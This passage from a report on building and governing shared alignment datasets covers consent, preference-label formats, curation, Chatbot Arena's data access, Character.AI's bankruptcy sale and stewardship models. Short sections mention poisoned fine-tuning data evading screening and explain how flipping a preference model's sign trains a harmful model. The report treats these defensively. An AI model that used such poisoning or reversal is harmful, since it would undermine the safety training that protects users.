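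Training a model was Biddulph's main purpose, but it is much harder to fit into this arrangement. The organisation would need its own powerful AI chips or would have to rent them from a company it trusted with the recordings. The resulting model might repeat parts of its training data or imitate the people in it, and no reviewer could check every possible output. To keep the recordings private, the organisation would probably have to keep the model on its own machines too and limit who could query it.

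## What rules should contributions follow, and how should they be checked?

Contributors need a data standard, a written set of rules for what a record contains and what others may do with it. Limiting who can open a recording doesn't help much if nobody knows what the people in it agreed to or what the contributor has already cut out. Somebody also has to check that contributions follow the rules and are worth keeping. Alignment researchers have little experience of doing this with recordings of their own work, so most of the evidence comes from preference data, research corpora, programmers' logs and genomics.

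### What a standard has to fix

A standard for alignment datasets has to cover file formats, metadata, the consent of everyone recorded, licensing, redactions, versioning and the right to withdraw. The table below fills these in for an invented research session. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes several of the metadata fields for AI coding agent logs.

| Element | Field | Sample entry |
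|---|---|---|
| Format | Files | Screen video (MP4), agent log (JSON), transcript (plain text) |
| Metadata | Record number | RS-2026-0417 |
| | Contributor | Person 173 |
| | Others recorded | Person 88 (voice only, from minute 40) |
| | Start and length | 14 April 2026, 09:14 UTC; 2 hours 35 minutes |
| | Task | Find out why a lie detector for language models fails on long conversations |
| | AI models | Requested: model A. Answered: model A, then model B from minute 95 |
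| | Outcome | Abandoned, because the test data contained duplicates |
| | Gaps | Paused for 18 minutes at 10:02 |
| Consent | Agreed uses | Both people: research, and training of non-public models. No imitation of either person |
| Licence | Terms of use | Approved researchers only; no passing on |
| Redaction | What is missing | Passwords and names (removed by software); two remarks about a colleague (removed by Person 173) |
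| Version | Record and standard | Version 2 of the record, under version 1.1 of the standard |
| Withdrawal | Procedure and copies | Either person can withdraw at any time; two teams hold version 1 |

The people in a recording consent to the use of information about themselves, while whoever owns the rights to the material grants the licence. If Person 88's employer owns the code on the screen, the employer can license the code, but only Person 88 can consent to the use of their voice.

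The entry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered because an agent's log can record the wrong model. Hou and colleagues followed 60 requests through a gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests on to an AI provider. The agent's log recorded a Claude model for all 60, but the gateway had sent them all to a different model, MiniMax-M2.7.

Software can fill in most of the metadata, but a person often has to record the outcome. When a session produces nothing, the researcher may have given up or the result may appear days later, and the log looks the same in both cases. Hou and colleagues require the outcome field only once the task is closed.

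The version number matters most when something has to be removed. In the example, Person 173 cut two remarks after two teams had downloaded version 1. The steward, the body legally and practically responsible for the collection, now has to ask both teams to replace their copies. If Person 173 withdrew altogether, the steward could delete its own copy and ask the teams to do the same, but it couldn't remove what a model had already learned from the recording. The steward should explain this limit before anyone agrees to take part.

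### Default rules for agent logs

Hou and colleagues also suggest rules for anyone who collects agent logs from a group of programmers. Collection should be opt-in, and each programmer should be able to withdraw consent. Published figures should cover a minimum number of people, so that no average reveals one person's behaviour. The collector should delete raw logs after a set time. Managers should see only group totals, and nobody should use the data to rank individuals.

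Meta's programme would have broken the first of these rules because staff couldn't refuse it on a work laptop. But the rules are untested. Hou and colleagues tried their record format on 51 sessions in a single group over 93 days. That was enough to find missing fields, but not to learn whether programmers would trust the safeguards.

Two of the rules would also need changes in an archive. A time limit on raw logs suits a company that wants to improve next month's work, but an archive keeps data for uses nobody has thought of yet. The archive could delete the video after a few years and keep the redacted transcript.

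The right to withdraw can also defeat the minimum group size. Suppose an archive reports that ten researchers abandoned an average of 12 experiments each last year. One of them withdraws, and the archive recalculates the figure for the other nine, which comes to 11. Anyone can now work out the missing person's number:

$$10 \times 12 - 9 \times 11 = 21$$

The archive could prevent this by leaving old figures as they are, or by updating them only after several people have withdrawn.

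### Preference data collected with different forms

Preference data has a much simpler format than a recording, but small differences in the question can change what an answer means. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between two responses. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of giving people more options.

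They randomly sampled 160 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Three members of their laboratory labelled each pair again. Each labeller could agree with the original choice, prefer the rejected answer, or mark both answers as good or both as bad. The majority decided the final label, and a pair on which all three disagreed counted as uncertain.

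| Final label | Share | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected answer is better | 25% | About 40 |
| Both are bad | 25% | About 40 |
| Uncertain | Under 5% | Under 8 |
| The chosen answer is better, or both are good | The remaining 45–50% | 72–80 |

The original choice therefore held up in at most half of the pairs. In one pair, a user who planned to rob a neighbour asked whether to go late at night. Both answers discussed the practicalities and neither discouraged the robbery, but the original worker still had to pick one.

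The three annotators often disagreed among themselves too. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.46. It compares the observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If all four labels were equally common, $P_e$ would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 60% of pairs. Clear mistakes in the original labels explained only 2% of the cases with low agreement. In most of the rest, the annotators valued different things, differed in how strict they were or faced a question of taste, such as what to visit in San Diego.

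Yeh and colleagues conclude that the extra options make feedback more reliable. Their study doesn't establish this, because nobody relabelled the same pairs with only two options. The annotators were also specialists from one laboratory, whose standards may differ from those of crowdworkers. The study is better evidence that annotators often choose an answer that a two-option form leaves out.

The usual preference model cannot use that answer because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding five points to both leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones can look identical in training. Perhaps for this reason, human preference datasets rarely let people say that they have no preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that the option is uncommon because it seems to convey no useful information.

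#### Why pooling goes wrong

Suppose two teams each label 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 400 of each team's pairs neither answer is better. The first team makes its workers choose, so it collects 1,000 preferences, 400 of them close to random. The second team lets its workers mark a tie, so it collects 600 preferences. Pooling the two sets gives 1,600 preferences, a quarter of which are noise from the first team. Nobody can trace that noise to its source unless the metadata records which labelling options the workers had.

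Some datasets labelled as preferences rely on website votes instead of direct comparisons. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes two. In StackExchange Preferences, the better answer depends on upvotes and on whether the site shows the answer as selected. In Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit comment counts as better than another if it appeared later but received more upvotes.

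Later studies record people's judgements in other forms. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Because slight preferences were unstable, the study tested models only on strong ones. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines "both bad" and "cannot judge" in a single label. Converting that label into Yeh and colleagues' "both bad" would require going back to the original pairs.

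*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes ties caused by indifference from ties caused by conflict between a person's own priorities. For example, someone might find one answer more honest and the other kinder. The study also finds that ignoring ties makes people's preferences harder to learn.

Agreement can be high even when annotators have more options. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people used four labels to compare 100 pairs of reasoning paths, and agreed closely even though each marked between 41 and 53 pairs as ties. They had specific criteria, while Yeh and colleagues let their annotators decide what "better" meant. A standard therefore needs to preserve the annotators' instructions as well as the label options.

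Forcing a choice also has some support, although the evidence comes from AI judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better but the judge had scored both the same. When the judge had to compare the two directly, it nearly always picked one and was right 78.5% of the time. But a forced choice can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges gave competing answers average scores less than half a point apart on a ten-point scale. They still chose winners when asked to compare the answers, and often chose differently when asked again. Forcing people to choose and then asking how sure they are might preserve faint preferences without presenting them as strong ones.

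#### Differences between the people asked

Even if every team used the same form, their data could conflict because different people filled it in. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven preference datasets. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 percentage points. A model trained on a mixture of the two may get conflicting training signals about when to refuse. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a milder conflict over politeness. People in PRISM, a dataset about contested values, preferred polite answers, while votes in the study's general arena data showed no clear preference for politeness.

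Curators can fix some of these problems afterwards. Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples that rewarded harmful answers, which improved safety on a standard test by 37% without harming overall performance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used AI to add the same labels for task, difficulty and quality to several datasets, so that developers could compare and mix them.

Nobody can tell from the text of two answers who judged them. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 people produced the judgements in Anthropic's dataset, but the release doesn't show which person made which. Researchers therefore can't use it to study how preferences differ between groups. PRISM includes demographic details for its more than 1,500 participants.

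### Standards without a central store

An organisation can write and maintain a standard without holding anyone's data. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) does this for genetic and medical data, which are private and often subject to legal limits on sharing. It began in January 2013, when 50 people from eight countries met and decided that they most needed a common framework of standards. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Alliance will build data-sharing future*, more than 60 organisations then agreed to set up a body modelled on the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for the web.

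GA4GH's standards work with both central databases and federated storage. *International federation of genomic medicine databases using GA4GH standards* (Thorogood et al., 2021) describes the federated approach. Researchers can find and query the data without moving them, according to Australian BioCommons. The standards cover ethical and legal rules, as well as how to confirm a researcher's identity and permissions, search for data, and encrypt and transfer files.

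An alignment organisation could do the same by writing a consent form, a list of metadata fields and a set of access levels. Researchers could then keep their recordings wherever they liked. GA4GH is a closer comparison than the Protein Data Bank because a genome, like a recording of a meeting, can reveal private information. Geneticists, however, have the advantage of agreeing on what they are describing.

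Writing standards takes a lot of skilled work, even without a database to run. GA4GH has more than 500 member organisations and its own staff, and some members assign experts to spend at least 30% of their time on its products. Ten experts at 30% would equal three full-time people, or about 0.5% of the 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. That share is small, but diverting it would matter in a field short of skilled researchers. GA4GH's membership indicates that organisations support the effort, but it doesn't measure how much data they share through it.

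### The risk of fixing a standard too early

If an alignment organisation had set a standard for preference data in 2022, it would probably have copied the two-option format that Bai and colleagues used. Developers would have built tools around that format, and contributors would have had no way to mark both answers as bad. In 2025, Yeh and colleagues still described the feedback format, the range of options and the interface design as under-explored.

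Process data is riskier because the field has less experience with it. Most of Hou and colleagues' outcome categories describe what happened to a piece of code, such as whether a project accepted it. They suit programmers, but a theorist who spends a month discovering that a definition doesn't work has produced no code, and the month might count as abandoned work even if it saved others from the same mistake. Replacing a widely used format can take decades, as it did for the Protein Data Bank.

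GA4GH tests products before it commits to them. Study groups establish what people need, and work streams write a standard to meet it. Member organisations pilot products in real settings, and every product goes through an approval process before GA4GH officially adopts it. In 2021 GA4GH had 24 "driver projects", genomics programmes whose needs guided the work, according to *GA4GH international policies and standards for data sharing*. An alignment organisation could pilot its standard with two or three research teams and see which fields they leave blank.

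Waiting for a perfect standard is also risky, because details that nobody records may be lost for good. The organisation could reduce both risks by standardising factual fields early and leaving interpretive ones open to change. Later users will need the date, the tools, the consent and the exact wording of a question, whatever theory they hold. Whether a session was a success is an interpretation, so it could be an optional field with categories that change between versions.

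Keeping the original answers also lets people test a conversion before they rely on it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) offers a method for data in which people both rated responses separately and compared them directly. It turns each pair of ratings into a preference or a tie, then checks how often the result matches the direct comparison. If the match is poor, the two forms measure different things, and the organisation should keep them separate.

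### How curators chose the Alignment Research Dataset

A record can follow a standard and still not be worth having, so somebody has to decide what belongs in a collection. Kirchner and colleagues' research corpus shows how much can depend on that decision.

They took the full text of each blog and recording they considered relevant. They built their classifier after noticing that the number of research papers in the collection dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They trained it on 80% of the papers they had and tested it on the other 20%.

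The classifier easily rejected papers on quantum physics but was less accurate on the other papers that alignment researchers cite, ranking about 75% of pairs correctly. Kirchner and colleagues then applied it to every paper in the AI section of arXiv and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%, more than six times the 707 papers they had chosen by hand.

Even a fairly good classifier can add many irrelevant papers when relevant ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 papers are about alignment, and that the classifier accepts half of those and 5% of the rest. It adds 500 relevant papers and 2,450 irrelevant ones, so only 17% of the additions are about alignment. The real result may have been much better, since papers on distant subjects are easy to reject. Kirchner and colleagues checked that the additions grew over time at the expected rate and left their map of the field intact, but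 neither check measured the share of the 4,621 additions that were about alignment. Reading a random 200 of them would have given a good estimate.

#### Upkeep and a warning about doom

The collection's descendant, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, depends on volunteers from Stampy, a project that answers the public's questions about AI safety. As of October 2024, they maintained the software that gathers the documents and said they were still cleaning the dataset so that they could update it more regularly. Anyone can suggest a new source. The volunteers take only selected posts from the large forums but copy many blogs in full.

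The volunteers warn that posts from the forum LessWrong give too much weight to "doom and existential risk", and advise care when training language models on them. The worry is reasonable, since text about AI in a model's pretraining data can affect how well aligned the model becomes. A collection can be a fair sample of what alignment researchers write and still be poor training data. A developer might leave out posts that someone looking for arguments about extinction would want.

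Each user can make that choice because the metadata for every document in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* includes its source. If LessWrong posts made up 40% of a user's training documents and the user wanted 10%, they could keep one LessWrong post in six at random and all the other documents, and the curators wouldn't have to delete anything.

#### Rights to other people's writing

The dataset carries the MIT licence, which lets people reuse and sell material with few conditions. But the volunteers can license only what they own or have permission to license. Copying an entire blog doesn't give them its author's rights, and an author who has never heard of the dataset can't have agreed to the licence. In some places the law may allow copying for research without permission, but that is different from a licence that lets anyone republish the text.

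The dataset has no field for the licence of each document, so a user who wants only texts whose authors allow reuse would have to check 14,271 documents one by one. Kirchner and colleagues had been more cautious with their 23 books, which they supplied only on request. Recording the licence as each source was added would have taken little work, and would have made it easier to find and remove an author's work if they objected.

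### Conversations written and rated by volunteers

In OpenAssistant, the crowd-sourcing project from 2023, volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant, and also rated what others had written. For Anthropic's dataset, paid workers wrote only the user's side and judged answers from a model. OpenAssistant's approach spreads the checking among many people, but it works only if the raters are careful and don't collude to get bad material accepted.

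Suppose that 5% of volunteers are hostile and that three randomly chosen volunteers vote on each contribution. The chance that at least two of the three are hostile is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

If volunteers can choose what to rate, two hostile people can approve each other's work and outvote an honest third. An organisation that relies on volunteers should therefore assign raters at random and make it hard for one person to open several accounts.

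### Careless and hostile contributions

Most bad contributions probably come from people who are tired, confused or in a hurry. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Some carelessness is harder to detect. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and models trained on unstable labels like these showed no visible change on the usual tests.

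*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends mixing in "golden questions", whose answers the organisation already knows. Suppose each worker must correctly answer at least eight of ten golden questions, each with two options. Someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time. The method works best where there is a correct answer, and it can't identify careless judgements on matters of taste, where honest people disagree.

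AI can do some of the checking, but probably not all of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset that people and AI curated together, and reports that automatic curation alone didn't give satisfactory results. It also acknowledges that some of the pairs the system discarded may have been correct or useful. An organisation should therefore keep rejected contributions for a while, with the reason for each rejection, so that someone can check whether its filters work.

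Hostile contributors are harder to stop because they can answer every golden question correctly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that screening can miss harmful training data. An organisation should still screen contributions, but it also needs a way to deal with harmful ones it discovers later.

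The steward can reliably remove a hostile contributor's records only if it knows where each record came from. A provenance record shows who contributed an item, when and with which tool, who approved it, and any later changes. Suppose a collection holds 200,000 records from 1,000 accounts, and one account turns out to be hostile. With provenance records, the steward can find that account's 300 contributions, remove them and recheck whatever else the same reviewers approved. Without them, it has to search all 200,000 records for contributions its checks have already missed.

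Recording provenance also reduces privacy, since the steward must be able to connect a contribution to a person. The steward can show dataset users a code such as "Person 173" and keep the real names in a separate system that very few staff can open. Contributors who want complete anonymity would have to give up the right to withdraw, because nobody could tell which records were theirs.

When the steward removes a record from the collection, it also has to tell everyone who downloaded a version containing that record, so it needs a list of recipients and a public list of withdrawn record numbers. Developers who have already trained a model on the record may have to return to a copy of the model from before that training and retrain it without the record. They can do that only if they saved such a copy and kept a list of the records they used.

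## Who should govern a shared collection?

When a contributor withdraws a record, the steward has to decide how hard to chase everyone who downloaded it. Most of a steward's decisions fall under six headings:

- what to collect, and from whom
- who may contribute
- who may use the data, and for what
- who pays
- how to settle disputes, for example when a contributor thinks the steward shared too much
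- what happens to the data if the organisation closes

A new steward can easily put off deciding how it will handle disputes and closure, because it has no disputes yet and doesn't expect to close. But it should settle both before it accepts any data, because it can't promise contributors much once it has run out of money.

Five kinds of organisation could govern a shared collection. The table gives the typical arrangement for each, though a written constitution could change most of the entries.

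| Steward | What to collect, and who contributes | Who may use the data | Who pays | Disputes | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Managers decide | The company, and others on its terms | Customers and investors | The company decides, then the courts | Creditors may sell the data |
| Independent non-profit | Its board decides | Anyone the board approves | Donors | The board or an outside panel | A similar charity can take over |
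| Members' consortium | Members or the host's staff decide | Members, and others for a fee | Members | Contracts between members | Members keep the copies they have licensed |
| Public body | Officials and expert committees decide | Usually anyone, with checks for private data | Taxpayers | Formal appeals | The government decides |
| Trust or cooperative | Contributors or their trustees decide | Users whom contributors accept | Users or donors | Contributors' votes or trustees' legal duties | Contributors decide, or the founding document does |

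### Paying members

The University of Pennsylvania has hosted the Linguistic Data Consortium since 1992. The US defence research agency, DARPA, paid to set it up because research on speech and language needed larger collections than one laboratory could afford. Members pay an annual fee and keep the right to use the datasets released that year, even if they later leave. Companies pay about ten times as much as universities. The fees support distribution, while grants and contracts pay for much of the new data.

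Every user signs a licence, which lets the consortium offer material that an open website couldn't. For example, a newspaper may let researchers analyse its archive but not republish it. Members have less control than the word "consortium" suggests, because the university employs the staff and membership is more like a subscription than a vote.

Alignment is probably too small a field to pay for a steward this way. If all 67 organisations in the 2025 count of technical AI safety groups joined, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each paying $20,000 a year and the other 63 paying $2,000 each, the total would be $206,000 a year, enough for one or two staff. The four companies would supply 39% of it, so the steward would find it hard to refuse their requests. Independent researchers would need free or cheap membership.

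### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a popular preference collection now controlled by a private company called Arena. According to Contrary Research, it began with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes determine a public ranking of models, and the questions and votes are also useful for training.

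In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models and estimated each developer's share of the data from its models' share of the battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, together slightly more than the 38.6% for all 124 models that anyone could download.

Part of the gap came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while those from the developer Reka peaked at 3.3%. Private testing widened the gap, because developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model at once. Meta had 27 in one month before it launched Llama 4. When some of the study's team entered three versions instead of one, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

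Developers also had different rights to the data. A company that runs its own model sees every question the model receives. A developer whose model runs on another company's machines could request only 20% of the data from its battles, although that did include the votes. Suppose there are 10,000 battles in a day. A developer that runs its own model gets 3,400 questions if the model appears in 34% of them. A developer whose model runs on another company's machines and appears in 3.3% of them can get only 66 of the model's 330 questions, so the first developer gets about 50 times as many. This example combines the extremes, so the usual gap was smaller.

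To test whether the data gave developers an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model on 23.5% of a set of difficult Arena questions. The version trained on 70% Arena data beat the same rival on 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the data had mainly taught it to do well on Arena-style questions.

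Arena took Singh and colleagues to claim that downloadable models had 8.8% of battles, and replied that the share was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings Singh and colleagues' own estimate to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the share. Arena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. In that experiment, an AI judge graded answers to 500 fixed questions, without human votes. The results show that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how far a model would climb in the public ranking.

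Arena also said that every developer could test as many private versions as Arena's systems could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the study's researchers work. But large companies still get more data because they have more versions to submit, as Arena acknowledged. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. That is sensible for a website, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

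Arena planned to state its testing policy more clearly, mark retired models and label some scores as provisional. None of these changes would give smaller developers more data. In slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues repeated their estimate that 61.4% of the data goes to developers of closed models, so the reply hadn't changed their minds. The visitors who supply the questions and votes have no formal say, and Arena is both a party to the dispute and the only body that can change the rules.

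### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company that goes bankrupt may also fail to keep its promises about data. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company offered its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or license. He wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had the right to collect the data used to build the models.

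Early on, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions, but Character.AI's draft contract for bidders contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million and had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The company asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

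A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected on 23 November to a planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some of the chats were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and each was linked to a profile and an internet address. The buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request. Yet Character.AI had told users in that policy that it didn't sell personal information for money. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms and, if any sale went ahead, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

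The signed contract of 16 November included promises from Character.AI about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be moved without further consent from anyone.

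Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid, worth over $32 million in total, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the buyer's previously secret owner as a venture fund, Octave Fund I.

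Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says that information is moving with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and chats, and that no under-18s' accounts will transfer. Excluding those accounts would meet one of the coalition's main demands but still leave about 19 million US accounts in the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data. As of 6 December, the sale still needed the court's approval. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the sale was expected to close around the end of the month.

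An alignment archive would have different contributors and probably no shareholders, but it could still fail with debts. Character.AI's chats went to auction despite a privacy policy. An archive could offer stronger protection by naming a successor in advance, binding it to the original consent terms and agreeing to delete whatever the successor can't accept. Lawyers would need to check that these terms would be enforceable in bankruptcy. Federated storage reduces the problem, since a failed steward would have only its catalogue to sell.

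### Dependence on one funder

A public body has no shareholders either, but it can lose its budget. The model-organism databases collect what biologists have learned about the genes of mice, fruit flies, zebrafish and other laboratory species. Most relied on one part of the US National Institutes of Health, the National Human Genome Research Institute, which moved in 2016 to cut their funding by 30%. Thousands of scientists signed a letter protesting the cut.

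Later that year, six of the databases and the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, formed the Alliance of Genome Resources. A central team does the work that is much the same for every species, building the common website, software and data formats. The separate databases still employ the curators, who do the specialist work of reading new papers and know the researchers working on their species.

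Sharing software can make up for only part of a cut like that. Suppose six databases each had a budget of 100 and spent 60 on curators and 40 on software. A 30% cut would reduce their total budget from 600 to 420. Keeping all the curators would cost 360, so the shared system would have to do the same job with 60, a quarter of the 240 previously spent on software.

The Alliance's members also still depended on federal funding. In 2025 the government cancelled a grant to Harvard that supported one member, the fruit-fly database FlyBase. FlyBase then laid off staff and asked laboratories for contributions.

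The Future Fund, which had listed an alignment data company among the projects it wanted to see, collapsed with FTX in November 2022. So a steward with a single donor should keep enough money in reserve to hand over its collection properly. For example, if closing down would take six months and cost $20,000 a month, it should stop taking new data when it has $120,000 left.

### Rules that tend to last

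In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them, though many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took control. She also described communities that had failed, and identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The right-hand column applies these principles to alignment data.

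| Ostrom's principle | Possible rule for alignment data |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A public list of approved users and what each may do |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Stricter rules for recorded meetings than for published posts |
| A say for those the rules affect | Contributors elect part of the board |
| Monitoring | Contributors can see who has opened their records |
| Graduated penalties | A warning, then suspension, then a ban |
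| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An outside panel with a short deadline |
| Recognition by outside authorities | Employers and funders accept the contributors' rules |
| Layers, for large systems | Each group manages its own records under a few common rules |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's design principles well supported, but the evidence comes mainly from natural resources. Unlike a fish stock, a dataset isn't depleted when people take copies. The scarce resource in an alignment archive is people's willingness to keep contributing, which a single leak or broken promise could end.

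Test questions are an exception, because they become less useful as they are used. Among the questions Singh and colleagues received from Arena, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. A developer that trained on December's questions would therefore have already seen some of January's.

The Alliance of Genome Resources fits Ostrom's last principle well. Chatbot Arena has a written policy, but its voters can't change it and no outside panel hears complaints. Meta's staff had even less say over the recording of their work. The volunteers who keep the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* are close to their users, but nobody is obliged to take over if they stop.

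A trust or cooperative builds most of these principles into its legal form. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds recordings of Māori speakers under a licence based on guardianship, and has turned down a company that wanted to buy speech data. This form suits process data because the contributors are the people a leak would hurt. But busy researchers may not turn up to vote, and a majority could approve a use that one of the people recorded strongly opposes. Individual consent should therefore come before any vote. A small non-profit could do the daily work, with trustees the contributors elect and can remove.

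Contributor control makes less sense for preference data. A few thousand people may supply the judgements, but the resulting model affects everyone who uses it. If only the contributors could vote, they would be making rules for millions of people who never chose them. The independent body that Bai and colleagues proposed would have to justify its choice of contributors, and it would need a board that answers to a wider public.

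### Choosing whom to ask

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on that choice. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants described their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating up to four answers to each opening message on a sliding scale. The researchers did not define a good answer, and they encouraged participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects. A code links each rating to the participant's profile.

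The models' ranking depended on where participants lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject, as one model did well in conversations about controversial topics but badly when people could talk about anything.

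Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew a group at random, found its favourite model and checked how the wider population had rated it. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of 100 white people chose models with higher average ratings across the US sample than representative groups of the same size did. However, non-white participants were worse off, which a steward that looked only at the average would have missed.

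A simple example shows how recruitment can decide a result. Suppose that 60% of group X prefers answer A to answer B, but only 30% of group Y does. If X makes up a share $w$ of the people asked, the share who prefer A is

$$0.6w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.3w$$

Answer A wins whenever $w$ is more than two-thirds. It gets 54% of the vote when 80% of the sample comes from X, and 45% when the groups are equal in size. Whoever sets the recruitment quotas can therefore decide the winner, even if nobody changes their mind and every vote is counted correctly.

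Representative recruitment doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the population. A sample that matches the US census doesn't represent the world, and Americans would be a small minority in a worldwide sample. None of the models could satisfy most people either. The most popular one in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. A steward should publish its quotas and the reasons for them, and release results by group so that developers can weight the groups differently.

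Consulting a varied group can be inexpensive. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in total. But they were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Reaching people who don't speak English or don't do online piecework would cost more. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people who give feedback rarely share in the profits, and that taking part achieves little unless developers act on the answers.

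### Can sharing alignment data do harm?

Bai and colleagues argued that alignment data, unlike language models, cannot be said to do harm. Later in the paper, they warned that a developer who can train a model to be harmless can also "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

The reversal is easy to carry out. Replacing the preference model's score $r$ with $-r$ turns every preference round:

$$P_{\text{reversed}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l)}} = 1 - P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

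An answer that had a 73% chance of winning now has a 27% chance. Swapping the two answers in every record has the same effect. Bai and colleagues mention that a bug once reversed the sign while researchers were training GPT-2 on human preferences. The model still wrote fluent text, but training pushed it towards negative sentiment.

Bai and colleagues themselves supplied an argument from harm, but it is weak for ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers. Someone who wants to misuse the data needs a model they can retrain, and with such a model they could instead write harmful examples or have another model generate them. Training on reversed preferences may make a model more likely to give dangerous help, but it adds little to the information the model can provide.

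The argument is stronger for other alignment datasets. An attacker can use a collection of successful attacks on a model's safeguards without reversing anything, at least until developers fix the weaknesses. Recordings of researchers can contain unpublished methods that make models more capable. Bai and colleagues made their claim about preference data, and a steward shouldn't extend it to these cases.

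### Open release or restricted access

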